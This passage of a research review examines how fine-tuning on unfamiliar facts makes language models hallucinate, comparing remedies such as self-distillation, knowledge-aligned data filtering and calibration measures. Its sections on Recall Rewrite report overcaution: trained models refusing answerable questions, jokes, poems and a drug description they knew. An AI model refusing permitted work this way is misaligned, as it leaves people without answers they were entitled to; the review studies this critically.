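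A model trained on Bergadena and thousands of similar names might learn to name an arbitrary country whenever a question contains something that looks like a town name. That habit would also affect questions about Milan. A model trained on names beginning with "Loc_" could learn the same habit for that format only, which would leave its answers about Milan unchanged. The graded series is also consistent with this explanation, because each step makes the names less like those of towns. The blind guesses that Kang and colleagues found are a similar habit, limited to unfamiliar questions.

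One problem with this explanation is that the model ended up giving the right country for every invented place. Because the countries were random, it could do that only by using the name. A habit of ignoring the name would therefore have to affect its answers about Milan but not its answers about Bergadena. This could have happened if the model learned the habit early and then memorised the invented places as exceptions, but interference is a simpler explanation.

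The wrong answers could provide a better test. If interference is responsible, the model should tend to place Milan in the countries of the invented towns whose keys are closest to Milan's. If the model is guessing, its errors should follow the overall mix of countries in the training data, regardless of which towns have the closest keys. Kaplan and colleagues report how often the model was wrong about real places, but they don't report this comparison.

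The experiment also can't separate the effect of similar meaning from that of shared spelling, because Bergadena contains tokens from real names. It would help to repeat the experiment with an invented name that has no familiar tokens, after the model has learned from other text that the name refers to a town.

### Losing sight of the name

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes that guessing can also result from a shift in attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. To answer a question about someone's occupation, a model can use what it has stored under the person's name, or it can use the word "occupation" and produce a common occupation such as "actor".

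Ghosal and colleagues analyzed this mathematically in a network with a single attention layer. They call the strength of the stored link between a name and its answer the fact's salience. Each training step shifts attention towards the token that better predicts the right answer. That token is the name when the fact has high salience, but it may be the one indicating the type of question when salience is low. Training on a low-salience fact about someone's occupation can therefore reduce attention to names in every question about occupations, because they all contain the same question-type token. The network can then give wrong answers about people whose occupations are still stored in its parameters, starting with the facts that have the lowest salience.

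In a simulation, the harm appeared even though every fact was in the pre-training data and the network could still complete it in the original format. So a weakly stored fact can be enough to cause damage, even if it isn't new.

The researchers then tested the idea on real models. They took questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and split them into two halves for training by the subjects' popularity on Wikipedia. Both halves taught the same three answers, and none of the test questions had those answers. Models trained on the popular half answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 37.4% for models trained on the obscure half. Models without fine-tuning answered 20.1% correctly, so even obscure facts helped overall, presumably by teaching the format. In Llama 2 7B, training on the obscure half also led to less attention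 to the subject's name.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* found a similar shift in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a year of birth, a year of death, a university and a major. They taught the model the facts for 2,000 of them through further pre-training, then used half of those people for fine-tuning and half for testing. The other 1,000 remained unknown to the model. The researchers then fine-tuned it on unknown facts of one type, such as majors, and known facts of the other three. Its accuracy on majors it had learned earlier fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell, though less, on the other types and on real questions based on Wikidata.

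Even a small number of unknown facts did severe damage if the training data contained no known facts of the same type. When the data still included known majors, accuracy declined slowly until unknown majors dominated. Attention to people's names fell in the same pattern as accuracy.

To test whether attention was the cause, the researchers added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before fine-tuning. This greatly reduced the damage to facts of the unknown type and to the Wikidata questions. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to names fell further with the penalty than without it, even as accuracy improved. The researchers explain that training on known facts normally increases attention to names, and the penalty also prevents this. Still, the result suggests that the share of attention a name receives is at best a rough indicator of what goes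 wrong.

### Have the old facts gone?

The most informative experiment in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* tests a way to repair the damage. The researchers fine-tuned the model on unknown facts, then on a small batch of known ones, a method they call KnownPatch. When known facts made up 20% of the training data, accuracy on questions about the invented people came close to that of a model fine-tuned only on known facts, and accuracy on the Wikidata questions slightly exceeded that model's. Mixing in the same known facts from the start helped less.

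The known facts in the patch were different from those in the test, and the patch helped even with types of fact it didn't contain. A model can't learn a person's university from examples about other people's majors, so much of what it seemed to have lost must still have been in its parameters. The late examples made it possible to retrieve that knowledge again.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *How do language models learn facts?*, using a much smaller model. They trained a 44-million-parameter network from scratch on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people, and did not occur when they fine-tuned the network on a subset of the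 original people.

They link the early collapse to overconfidence. As soon as the network learned facts about particular people in pre-training, it also began making confident predictions about people it had never seen. Fine-tuning first had to undo these wrong predictions, and the corrections damaged the network's stored knowledge. Mixing some of the original biographies into the new data helped the network recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

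Zucchet and colleagues checked whether attention caused the damage and found that attention patterns hardly changed. They then reproduced the main effects in a toy network with no attention. They conclude that the damage is mostly in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many of a network's facts. Consistent with this, Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the feed-forward layers, with the attention layers frozen, caused the full loss on held-out facts.

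These findings conflict, but the studies examined different situations. Zucchet and colleagues trained their network only on biographies in which the name was always essential, so training was unlikely to make it stop using names. The attention studies used models that had been pre-trained on ordinary text and were still learning a question format. In the main experiments of *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, fine-tuning lasted only three epochs, too short for the model to memorise most of the new facts. At that stage, relying on the type of question is a good way to reduce the loss. Once a model has memorised all its training facts, as in the invented-place experiment, it must be using the names again, and any remaining damage is more likely to come from interference. Nobody seems to have tracked both effects through one long training run.

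### How one odd sentence spreads

The size of the disturbance also depends on how improbable the new answer was. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one per experiment. Each text led up to one of 12 keywords, all colours, places, jobs or foods. One text, a fanciful passage about hurricanes, ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also gave "vermilion" as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

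They call this priming and measure it by how much more probable the keyword becomes in other sentences on the same theme:

priming = average of (probability after learning / probability before learning)

The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in the new text before training. When that probability was below about one in a thousand, training on the text usually caused priming, and above that it caused very little. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three presentations of a text were enough to produce it. Each keyword appeared in 110 texts and the researchers tested it on the same sentences each time, so the pattern isn't simply due to some words being rarer than others. But priming is measured as a ratio, so a word that becomes a hundred times as probable may still be improbable.

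Sun and colleagues say they do not yet know the mechanism behind priming. One possible explanation is that a surprising text requires a larger change to the model. Raising a word's probability from 1 in 100,000 to one half increases its log-odds by 11.5, compared with 2.2 if it starts at 1 in 10. If priming were a by-product of this change, it should grow as the model memorises the text. Sun and colleagues found this in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

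They also tested the role of probability directly by rewriting the 48 texts that caused the most priming, so that intermediate statements led up to the keyword and made it less surprising. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other models, which still learned the original text. This is good evidence that low probability contributes to priming, although the rewriting also changed other features of the texts.

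Some facts labelled Unknown may be stored in the model but hard to produce. The work on priming suggests that training on them could still disturb other answers, just because the answers being trained were improbable in that context.

### Why unrelated questions suffer

Gekhman and colleagues found that learning Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on relations absent from the training data, such as who founded a company. The invented-place experiment doesn't test this, because its new and old facts were all about which country a place is in. The main experiment by Kaplan and colleagues doesn't test it either, because its held-out facts belonged to the four relations in the training set.

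Their memory model can account for a small effect at most. A company's key is somewhat similar to a town's, so learning about towns changes the company's scores a little. But the change mainly favours the names of countries, which rarely compete with a founder's name. This is consistent with the priming experiments, in which a newly learned colour spread mostly to other sentences about colours, and much less to sentences about jobs or countries.

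Shared wording may explain more of the damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* tested this with reasoning questions about the invented people. The researchers wrote variants of each question that kept or changed its wording and its meaning. They then trained the model on unknown facts using the original question and measured how much accuracy fell on each variant.

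| Variant | Tokens shared with the training question | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the wording removed most of the damage, but changing only the meaning made little difference. Questions in EntityQuestions are short and follow fixed patterns, so "Who founded X?" shares much of its wording with other questions in the set. If fine-tuning teaches a model to rely on those shared words instead of the name, it would do the same for relations not covered in fine-tuning. This would be a more specific form of the guessing habit, triggered by how questions are worded.

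The evidence for interference is strongest where the new and old facts concern the same kind of thing. For unrelated relations, a change in how the model uses the question explains more of the damage, and the repair by KnownPatch supports this explanation. The evidence that limited capacity causes the damage is weak at the scales tested so far.

### Protecting old facts

Kaplan and colleagues propose two remedies, one for developers who don't need the new facts and one for those who do. The first is to train only the attention layers and freeze everything else, so that the model still learns the format but hardly any new facts. According to an appendix to the paper, training the whole attention block is not enough to prevent forgetting, and training has to be restricted to a single part of it. But training the whole block worked well for the 1.5B model, so it is unclear how well the method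 works for larger models.

The second remedy is self-distillation. The researchers train the model on known facts for one epoch, save a copy as the "teacher", and continue training on all the facts with an extra penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × distance between the teacher's probabilities and the model's

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ is 1. The researchers compute the divergence on the training examples, so the method needs no list of the facts it should protect.

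A model can still learn a new fact under this penalty. Suppose the teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.6 for Bergadena, Spain 0.3 and Greece 0.1, and the training answer is Greece. When the probabilities are compared at a temperature of 1, the loss is lowest if the model's probabilities are the average of the teacher's and the target's, which gives Greece 0.55, Italy 0.30 and Spain 0.15. Greedy decoding then returns Greece, but the model has changed much less than ordinary training would require. The experiments used a temperature of 0.5, which changes the numbers but still leaves Greece the most likely answer.

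| Training of Qwen 2.5-1.5B | Unknown facts learned | Held-out facts right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |

With self-distillation, accuracy on old facts fell only about 2 points from its 93% peak, and the model still learned almost as much. With methods that instead limit how far the parameters can move, including LoRA, accuracy ended between 80% and 84%. Based on the memory model, this may be because a limit on the parameters treats all changes of the same size alike, while self-distillation's penalty on changes in probabilities acts directly on the scores of competing answers, where interference causes errors. In a test with invented places, applying the penalty to only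 the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens did not help.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only incidentally. They measured response quality by how often a judge model chose the responses over reference answers.

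| Training on Alpaca | Responses preferred | Known facts right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| All parameters | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Accuracy in the ordinary run rose to 86.9% after three epochs, then fell 7.4 points to 79.5%. The paper reports losses of 1.7 and 0.9 points for the other two runs, measured from that same peak. But neither run reached that peak, and both ended at their own highest values. The test contained only 229 known facts, and the ordinary run got about six fewer right than the base model. The differences in preferred responses are also small, given that repeated evaluations of the base model varied by a point or two. These results point in the same direction as the controlled experiment but add little precision.

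Sun and colleagues found another remedy by accident and don't know why it works. When they discarded the largest 8% of the parameter updates, priming in PaLM 2 fell by a median of 96%, and the model still learned the text.

All these remedies preserve answers a model could already give. Self-distillation keeps a model's outputs close to those of a teacher that always answers, so a model that made up the country of an unfamiliar town before training would probably still do so afterwards.

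## Can fine-tuning data be matched to what the model already knows?

Self-distillation and freezing part of the network change how a model learns from its fine-tuning data. A developer can also change the data so that no target answer requires a fact the base model lacks. Training then never rewards the model for stating a fact it hasn't learned, and the model has few improbable new answers to memorise. *Stick to What You Know*, a study by Arthur Becker, Jakob Kemmler and colleagues, calls this knowledge-aligned supervised fine-tuning and compares several versions.

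Every method of matching fine-tuning data to a model's knowledge has to approximate what the model knows. One way is to let the base model write the target answers, on the assumption that it will use only what it knows. The other is to keep the human-written answers, estimate which of their claims the model knows, and remove the rest.

### Refusals and self-written answers

The earliest of these methods changed whole answers. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023) trained models to refuse questions outside their knowledge, and found that refusing carried over to tasks that were not in the training data. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which developers replace the answers to questions the model gets wrong with refusals, much as Gekhman and colleagues did.

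Meta included a similar step in training Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. Meta took passages from the pre-training data, had Llama 3 write questions about them, sampled its answers, and checked these against the passages. Where the answers were consistently wrong, Meta trained the model to refuse. Because the questions came from pre-training text, the model had been trained at least once on the facts it consistently got wrong, but had failed either to learn or to retrieve them.

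A refusal is a sensible training target when a question has one short answer, but a biography contains dozens of claims, and the model's knowledge may cover only some of them. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had the base model generate the training answers for instructions that call for facts, such as a request for a short history of coffee. They kept the human-written answers for other instructions, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon, and used a model to separate the two groups. For each factual instruction, they prompted the base model with five similar instructions and their human-written answers, then used the ten answers it generated as training targets.

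In Llama 2 70B, FLAME raised the share of true claims in biographies from 44.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 49.5%. The average biography had 1.2 fewer true claims and 7.3 fewer false ones. The base model, when shown five example biographies, reached 53.1%, so FLAME recovered a little more than half of the accuracy lost in ordinary fine-tuning. The method is limited by the base model, which gets nearly half its claims wrong and so will write many falsehoods into its own training data.

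### Removing improbable claims

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, kept the human answers and used the model's probabilities to pick out claims it probably doesn't know. They split each answer into single claims. For every token of a claim, they collected the most probable alternatives at that position, and a second model judged whether each one kept the meaning, contradicted it, or did neither. Their measure, claim-conditioned probability, ignores the alternatives that do neither:

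token score = P(alternatives with the same meaning) / P(alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning)

claim uncertainty = 1 − product of the token scores

Suppose a training answer contains "Tavoria's capital is New Carrow Bay". After "Tavoria's capital is", the model gives "New" a probability of 0.3 and "Port" 0.1. It gives "a" 0.6 because many writers would continue with something like "a busy harbour town". The word "a" doesn't contradict the claim, so the measure leaves it out and scores "New" as 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 instead of 0.3. This corrects for one harmless cause of low probability, that the writer could have said something else.

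Claims in the most uncertain quarter of the dataset count as unknown. This cut-off is relative, so it removes a quarter of the claims whether the model knows nearly all of them or very few.

Wu and colleagues used these labels in two ways. The first deletes the uncertain claims and joins the rest into a fluent answer. The second, called UNIT, leaves the answer intact and adds a note listing the uncertain claims, so the model learns to write such notes.

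They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a collection of detailed human answers and tested it on biographies and on WildHalu, a set of questions about varied real-world entities. Training on the whole collection instead of a tenth of it lowered the share of true claims from 56.5% to 50.2% on biographies and from 82.2% to 73.8% on WildHalu. After they deleted the uncertain claims, more data raised the share instead. Training lasted only three epochs, far fewer than it took to do serious damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, so early stopping may not be enough when the training answers are long and varied. However, a judge model told to disregard truth rated the answers as less helpful after the deletions.

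The notes identified false claims only slightly better than chance. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that a note listed and the share of true claims that it left out. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure, and their models scored between 50.5% and 54.7%. The best possible cut-off, chosen with hindsight, reached only about 62%. But these figures measure how well false claims were detected, and a model can have learned a falsehood thoroughly. A measure that is poor at finding errors could therefore still be useful for finding facts the model lacks.

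### Ten answers for every claim

Becker and colleagues estimate knowledge by asking the base model questions. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has six steps:

1. Split each human answer into claims, including unstated knowledge that the answer depends on, such as the form of a haiku. Keep all claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. Write five questions about each of the other claims.
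3. Sample two answers to each question from the base model at a temperature of 0.5.
4. Judge whether each of the ten answers entails the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it.
5. Count the claim as known if at least two questions received an entailing answer and at most two received a contradicting one.
6. Rewrite the human answer without the unknown claims, or replace it with a refusal if too little remains.

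OpenAI's gpt-5-mini carries out every step except the third. The researchers applied the method with two open base models to 3,468 answers from Open Assistant, a dataset written by volunteers. Of the claims that required stored knowledge, 20.6% were unknown to Qwen 3 4B, and 302 answers became refusals. The figures for OLMo 3 7B were 19.3% and 292.

One human answer gave dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. All ten of Qwen's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The rewritten answer leaves out the 85% figure, although it was correct, and keeps the rest of the human answer.

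The rule about contradictions makes this a demanding test. If every answer that doesn't entail a claim contradicts it, the claim passes only when both answers are right for at least three of the five questions. If the model is right 70% of the time, independently on each attempt, the claim passes about half the time. If the model is right 50% of the time, the claim passes about one time in ten. SliCK's much looser test would label the fact Known at either accuracy.

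Some claims fail because of how their questions are worded. One claim was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but every question also asked for the city, and three of the questions received an answer with the wrong city. Recall Rewrite removed this claim but kept a nearly identical one whose questions had mentioned the previous capital. Of the 8,199 claims it removed for Qwen, 19% had received no contradicting answers.

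### Probability against repeated recall

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data for five epochs and tested it on 500 WildHalu entities and 500 biographies. Their comparison included the claim-deleting version of UNIT and their own variant of FLAME, Evidence Rewrite, which checks the base model's answers against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported claims. The table gives the share of claims that an automatic fact-checker found supported, with the number of supported claims in brackets.

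| Training data | WildHalu | WildHalu refusals | Biographies | Biography refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers (standard SFT) | 76.6% (8,059) | 2 | 36.0% (5,061) | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% (7,882) | 6 | 34.0% (5,066) | 6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% (7,842) | 1 | 42.3% (3,663) | 6 |
| UNIT, uncertain claims deleted | 81.2% (8,111) | 0 | 45.1% (5,043) | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% (6,157) | 55 | 56.2% (2,561) | 252 |

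FLAME did slightly worse than standard SFT here, probably because a 4-billion-parameter model has learned far fewer facts than the 70-billion-parameter model in the original study, so its own answers contain more falsehoods. Evidence Rewrite did better after removing unsupported claims from such answers, which fits this explanation.

The last two rows compare UNIT, which filters by probability, with Recall Rewrite, which filters by repeated recall. Recall Rewrite does better by 3.0 percentage points on WildHalu and 11.1 on biographies. This may not be because probability is the poorer guide to what a model knows, since the two methods differ in several other ways. Most importantly, Recall Rewrite puts 302 refusals into the training data, and the resulting model declined to write half the biographies.

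A model that declines the hard cases will look more accurate on the rest. We can estimate this effect because Becker and colleagues also report results for the 248 people about whom both the standard and the Recall Rewrite models wrote. About 49% of the standard model's claims about these people were true, compared with 36% for all 500. Recall Rewrite's share was 56%. So roughly 12 points of its 20-point advantage over the standard model came from the choice of whom to write about, and 8 from better biographies. UNIT's model wrote about nearly everyone and would presumably also have scored higher on the easier half.

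When the researchers limited the training refusals to 100, Recall Rewrite's shares fell to 82.8% on WildHalu and 43.9% on biographies, about the same as UNIT's, and it still produced fewer supported claims. Two stricter versions of the recall test reached 49.3% and 49.8% on biographies with the same number of refusals. They also removed 38% and 46% of the claims that needed stored knowledge, so they may have done better because they removed more claims rather than because they selected them better.

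Both filters rely on probability. The share of right answers among the ten samples estimates the probability of the right answer in any wording, averaged over five questions. Claim-conditioned probability covers one wording in one place, after the model has processed the beginning of a correct human answer, which may give away what follows. The comparison is therefore about which way of measuring probability is the better sign of knowledge. Repeated sampling is plausibly better, since it depends less on a particular sentence, but the evidence for this is thin when refusals are kept low.

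### How much unfamiliar material does harm?

The clearest experiment in *Stick to What You Know* varied only the share of known claims. Every run used the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. Of the claims that needed stored knowledge, the researchers kept only known ones, only unknown ones, or equal numbers of each.

| Known claims | WildHalu, supported | WildHalu refusals | Biographies, supported | Biography refusals |
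|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 |

Half-unknown data did about as much harm as data with no known claims. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments with short answers, the harm grew roughly in proportion to the share of unknown claims. The same pattern here would put the middle row halfway between the others. Perhaps the harm from a long answer depends on whether the model has to go beyond its knowledge at all, which an answer with six unknown claims demonstrates almost as well as one with twelve.

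The refusal counts fit this explanation. All three models trained on the same 302 refusals, but one declined to write 214 biographies and another declined only four. Refusals in the training data seem to work only if the other examples don't contradict them by stating facts the model doesn't know. Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment led to a similar conclusion.

The evidence that unfamiliar training targets cause false claims is stronger in this experiment than in the comparison of methods, but the experiment covers one base model and one dataset. Answer length also varied, from an average of 16.5 claims in the first run to 12.6 in the last, because known claims are more common than unknown ones. Because the first model refused so many biographies, its lead on them again comes partly from leaving out the hard cases.

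### What the extra caution costs

Compared with standard SFT, Recall Rewrite produced 24% fewer supported claims on WildHalu and 49% fewer on biographies. The study's main score doesn't reflect this loss because it counts every refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused everything would score 100. On biographies, the score rises from 34.1 to 76.4, but 50.4 of the 76.4 points come from the 252 refusals. Becker and colleagues warn that the higher score shouldn't be taken to mean that the model writes better while covering as much.

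Many of the refusals were reasonable. The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe 252 people. The standard model wrote about 248 of them, and for 224 of those, less than 40% of its claims were true. For example, the standard model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. The refusals on WildHalu were less reasonable. The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe Lovenox, a blood thinner, although all 21 of the standard model's claims about it were correct.

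UnknownBench contains equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. In one part, the unanswerable questions are real questions with a noun replaced by an invented concept. Recall Rewrite raised refusals of these from 51% to 79%. Refusals of the answerable questions also rose, from 24% to 47%, as calculated from the published figures. The share of questions that the model appropriately answered or refused rose only from 63.3% to 65.9%.

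The model even refused to write jokes and poems, seemingly because the rewriting step had wrongly replaced answers to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with refusals. In seven cases it inserted a refusal although the filter had removed nothing. Such mistakes would be easy to prevent. Otherwise the model lost little general ability. It averaged 68.9 on four tests of coding, arithmetic, instruction-following and common misconceptions, compared with 69.8 for standard SFT.

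The recall test is also laborious, and although it cost only about $44 for this small dataset, modern instruction datasets can be hundreds of times larger. Becker and colleagues consider it more useful for diagnosis than as a complete method.

### Later training stages

Commercial models go through more training after SFT, and this can reduce false claims without any filtering of the SFT data. The developers of OLMo 3 published a version of the model after each of three successive stages: SFT; direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table compares these versions with two models that Becker and colleagues trained from the same base model, using the 500 biographies. The numbers of false claims are estimates calculated from the published shares.

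| OLMo 3 7B | Refusals | Supported claims | False claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 30.7% |
| Official, after DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 45.7% |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 51.8% |
| Standard SFT on Open Assistant | 3 | 5,347 | 9,000 | 37.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 4,200 | 47.3% |

The later stages cut false claims by more than half and left slightly more true ones than before. Recall Rewrite removed a similar proportion of the false claims but lost 30% of the true ones. On WildHalu, however, Recall Rewrite scored higher, reaching 82.7% while the official versions stayed between 76.6% and 78.5%. This is not a controlled comparison, because the official models trained on much more data, and nobody has yet tested whether combining the two approaches would give the benefits of both.

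Later training stages don't always reduce hallucination. When Lin and colleagues applied DPO to Llama 2 70B with preferences for answers that followed instructions well, the average biography gained 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones. These preferences favoured long, detailed answers. FLAME adds preference pairs that favour the more factual of the model's own answers. After FLAME's versions of both SFT and DPO, biographies had more true claims and fewer false ones than after the standard versions.

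A pilot study with Llama 2 7B instead used DPO to favor biographies written with the help of retrieved documents over the model's own. Although the preferred biographies were more accurate, the share of true claims in the model's output fell from 35.7% before DPO to 23.5% after. Unfamiliar facts can therefore do harm at the preference stage too, and in this experiment they did more harm there than in SFT. Rewarding abstention, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments, is another way to use this stage, but it risks excessive refusal.

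### Teaching the facts first

All these methods treat the model's knowledge as fixed and adjust the data to match it. A developer who needs the missing facts can instead teach them to the model before SFT. *Stick to What You Know* cites Yujian Liu and colleagues (2025), who added relevant facts through continued pre-training, or further training on ordinary text. This suits new facts better than SFT does, because a model usually has to see a fact many times to learn it, and SFT datasets are small. The target answers in SFT are then familiar to the model. But the extra training can damage older knowledge, as it did in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies.

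In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) expanded the training data in steps. They sorted a large set of questions into SliCK's categories and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B with LoRA on the MaybeKnown ones, which Gekhman and colleagues had found the most useful. When test accuracy peaked, they sorted all the questions again and began a second stage of training on everything that was now MaybeKnown, including facts that had earlier been WeaklyKnown or Unknown. To limit forgetting, they mixed in a fresh sample of HighlyKnown facts in every epoch. With the second stage, the model gained 24% more knowledge from fine-tuning on this dataset.

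In the second sorting, 31% of the WeaklyKnown facts and 3.4% of the Unknown ones had moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, although the first stage had trained only on MaybeKnown facts. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 43% and 8.3%. Some facts change category by chance whenever the test is repeated, but Li and colleagues retested the untrained model and concluded that fine-tuning caused a significant part of the change. They suggest that the model inferred these facts from others it had learned. Alternatively, the facts may have been in the parameters from the start, and fine-tuning made them easier to produce. The model could now answer thousands of questions that it had earlier failed on every attempt, without having trained on their answers.

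## How well does output probability track whether an answer is right?

Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model may store some facts but give the right answers too little probability for them to show up in samples. But someone using probability as a warning sign doesn't know the right answer and can look only at the probability of the answer the model gave. That probability can be high or low whether or not the model has stored the fact. The table shows an invented example of each case and how often it occurs among 100 questions put to an imaginary model.

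| | Answer has high probability | Answer has low probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fact stored | "Paris" for the capital of France, at 0.98 (60 questions) | "New Carrow Bay" for the capital of Tavoria, at 0.3, with most of the rest on longer wordings of the same answer (20 questions) |
| Fact not stored | The largest port of an obscure island, named as its capital at 0.9 because travel writers mention it so often (2 questions) | A date for a stranger's birthday, at 0.003 (18 questions) |

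For this model, 18 of the 20 missing facts (90%) come with a low probability, so missing knowledge usually means low probability. The converse needs separate evidence, and it does not hold here, because only 18 of the 38 low-probability answers (47%) concern missing facts.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose a model gives five answers a probability of 0.8 and five others a probability of 0.4. If four of the first five and two of the other five are right, the model is perfectly calibrated on these answers. Researchers measure miscalibration by grouping a model's answers by probability and finding the gap between the average probability and the share of right answers in each group. The average gap is the expected calibration error, which is 0 in this example.

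A calibrated model's probabilities can still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model gave all ten answers a probability of 0.6, it would be calibrated, since six are right, but its probabilities couldn't be used to pick out those six. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right answer has a higher probability than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. In the original example, where the probabilities vary, the six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher probability in 12 pairs, the same probability in 10 and the lower one in 2, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

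The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the probability assigned to an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

| Probabilities given to the two groups of five | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
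| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The model in the last row is badly overconfident, but it ranks its answers as well as the one in the first row. A developer who had measured how often it is right at each probability could treat 0.99 as 0.8 and 0.95 as 0.4. This correction wouldn't help the model that gives every answer 0.6, because its right and wrong answers get the same probability.

### From GPT-2 to chat models

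Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found that the models' probabilities were not well calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave multiple-choice questions with lettered options to Anthropic base models of up to 52 billion parameters and read off the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

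These results depend on showing the model lettered options. Kadavath and colleagues would not expect a model to be calibrated without them, because the probability of an answer would be split among its different wordings. Choosing among listed options is also easier than knowing whether any of them is right. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model was biased against choosing it.

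The models did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false. On a mixture of right answers and randomly chosen wrong ones, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. It was worse at judging its own answers. Without solved examples in the prompt, the probability it gave to "true" was usually close to 0.5. These probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so the model ranked answers much better than its calibration would suggest.

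The probability of a freely written answer was also informative on TriviaQA, where the greedy answer's average loss per token tended to be lower when the answer was right. But on programming tasks, the entropy of sampled answers predicted correctness less well as models grew, partly because larger models wrote more varied correct solutions.

A right answer doesn't always require knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked a number at random would be right about three times in four.

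In tests by Kadavath and colleagues, reinforcement learning from human preferences made calibration look much worse. OpenAI measured a similar decline in GPT-4. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that this training concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward. When they raised the temperature to 2.5, calibration largely recovered on three tests. With two options, this temperature turns a probability of 0.97 into 0.80. If later training mostly inflates probabilities, a threshold chosen for a base model will be wrong for the chat model, but the chat model's probabilities may still rank its answers well.

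### Reasoning models

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The final answer's probability then depends on that reasoning, which often already contains the answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) encountered this problem.

The researchers in that study had registered a plan to compare token probabilities with accuracy, but found the comparison was biased. This is because once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is bound to be probable in the final answer.

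The probability of an answer before any reasoning is a sum over all the reasoning the model might produce:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

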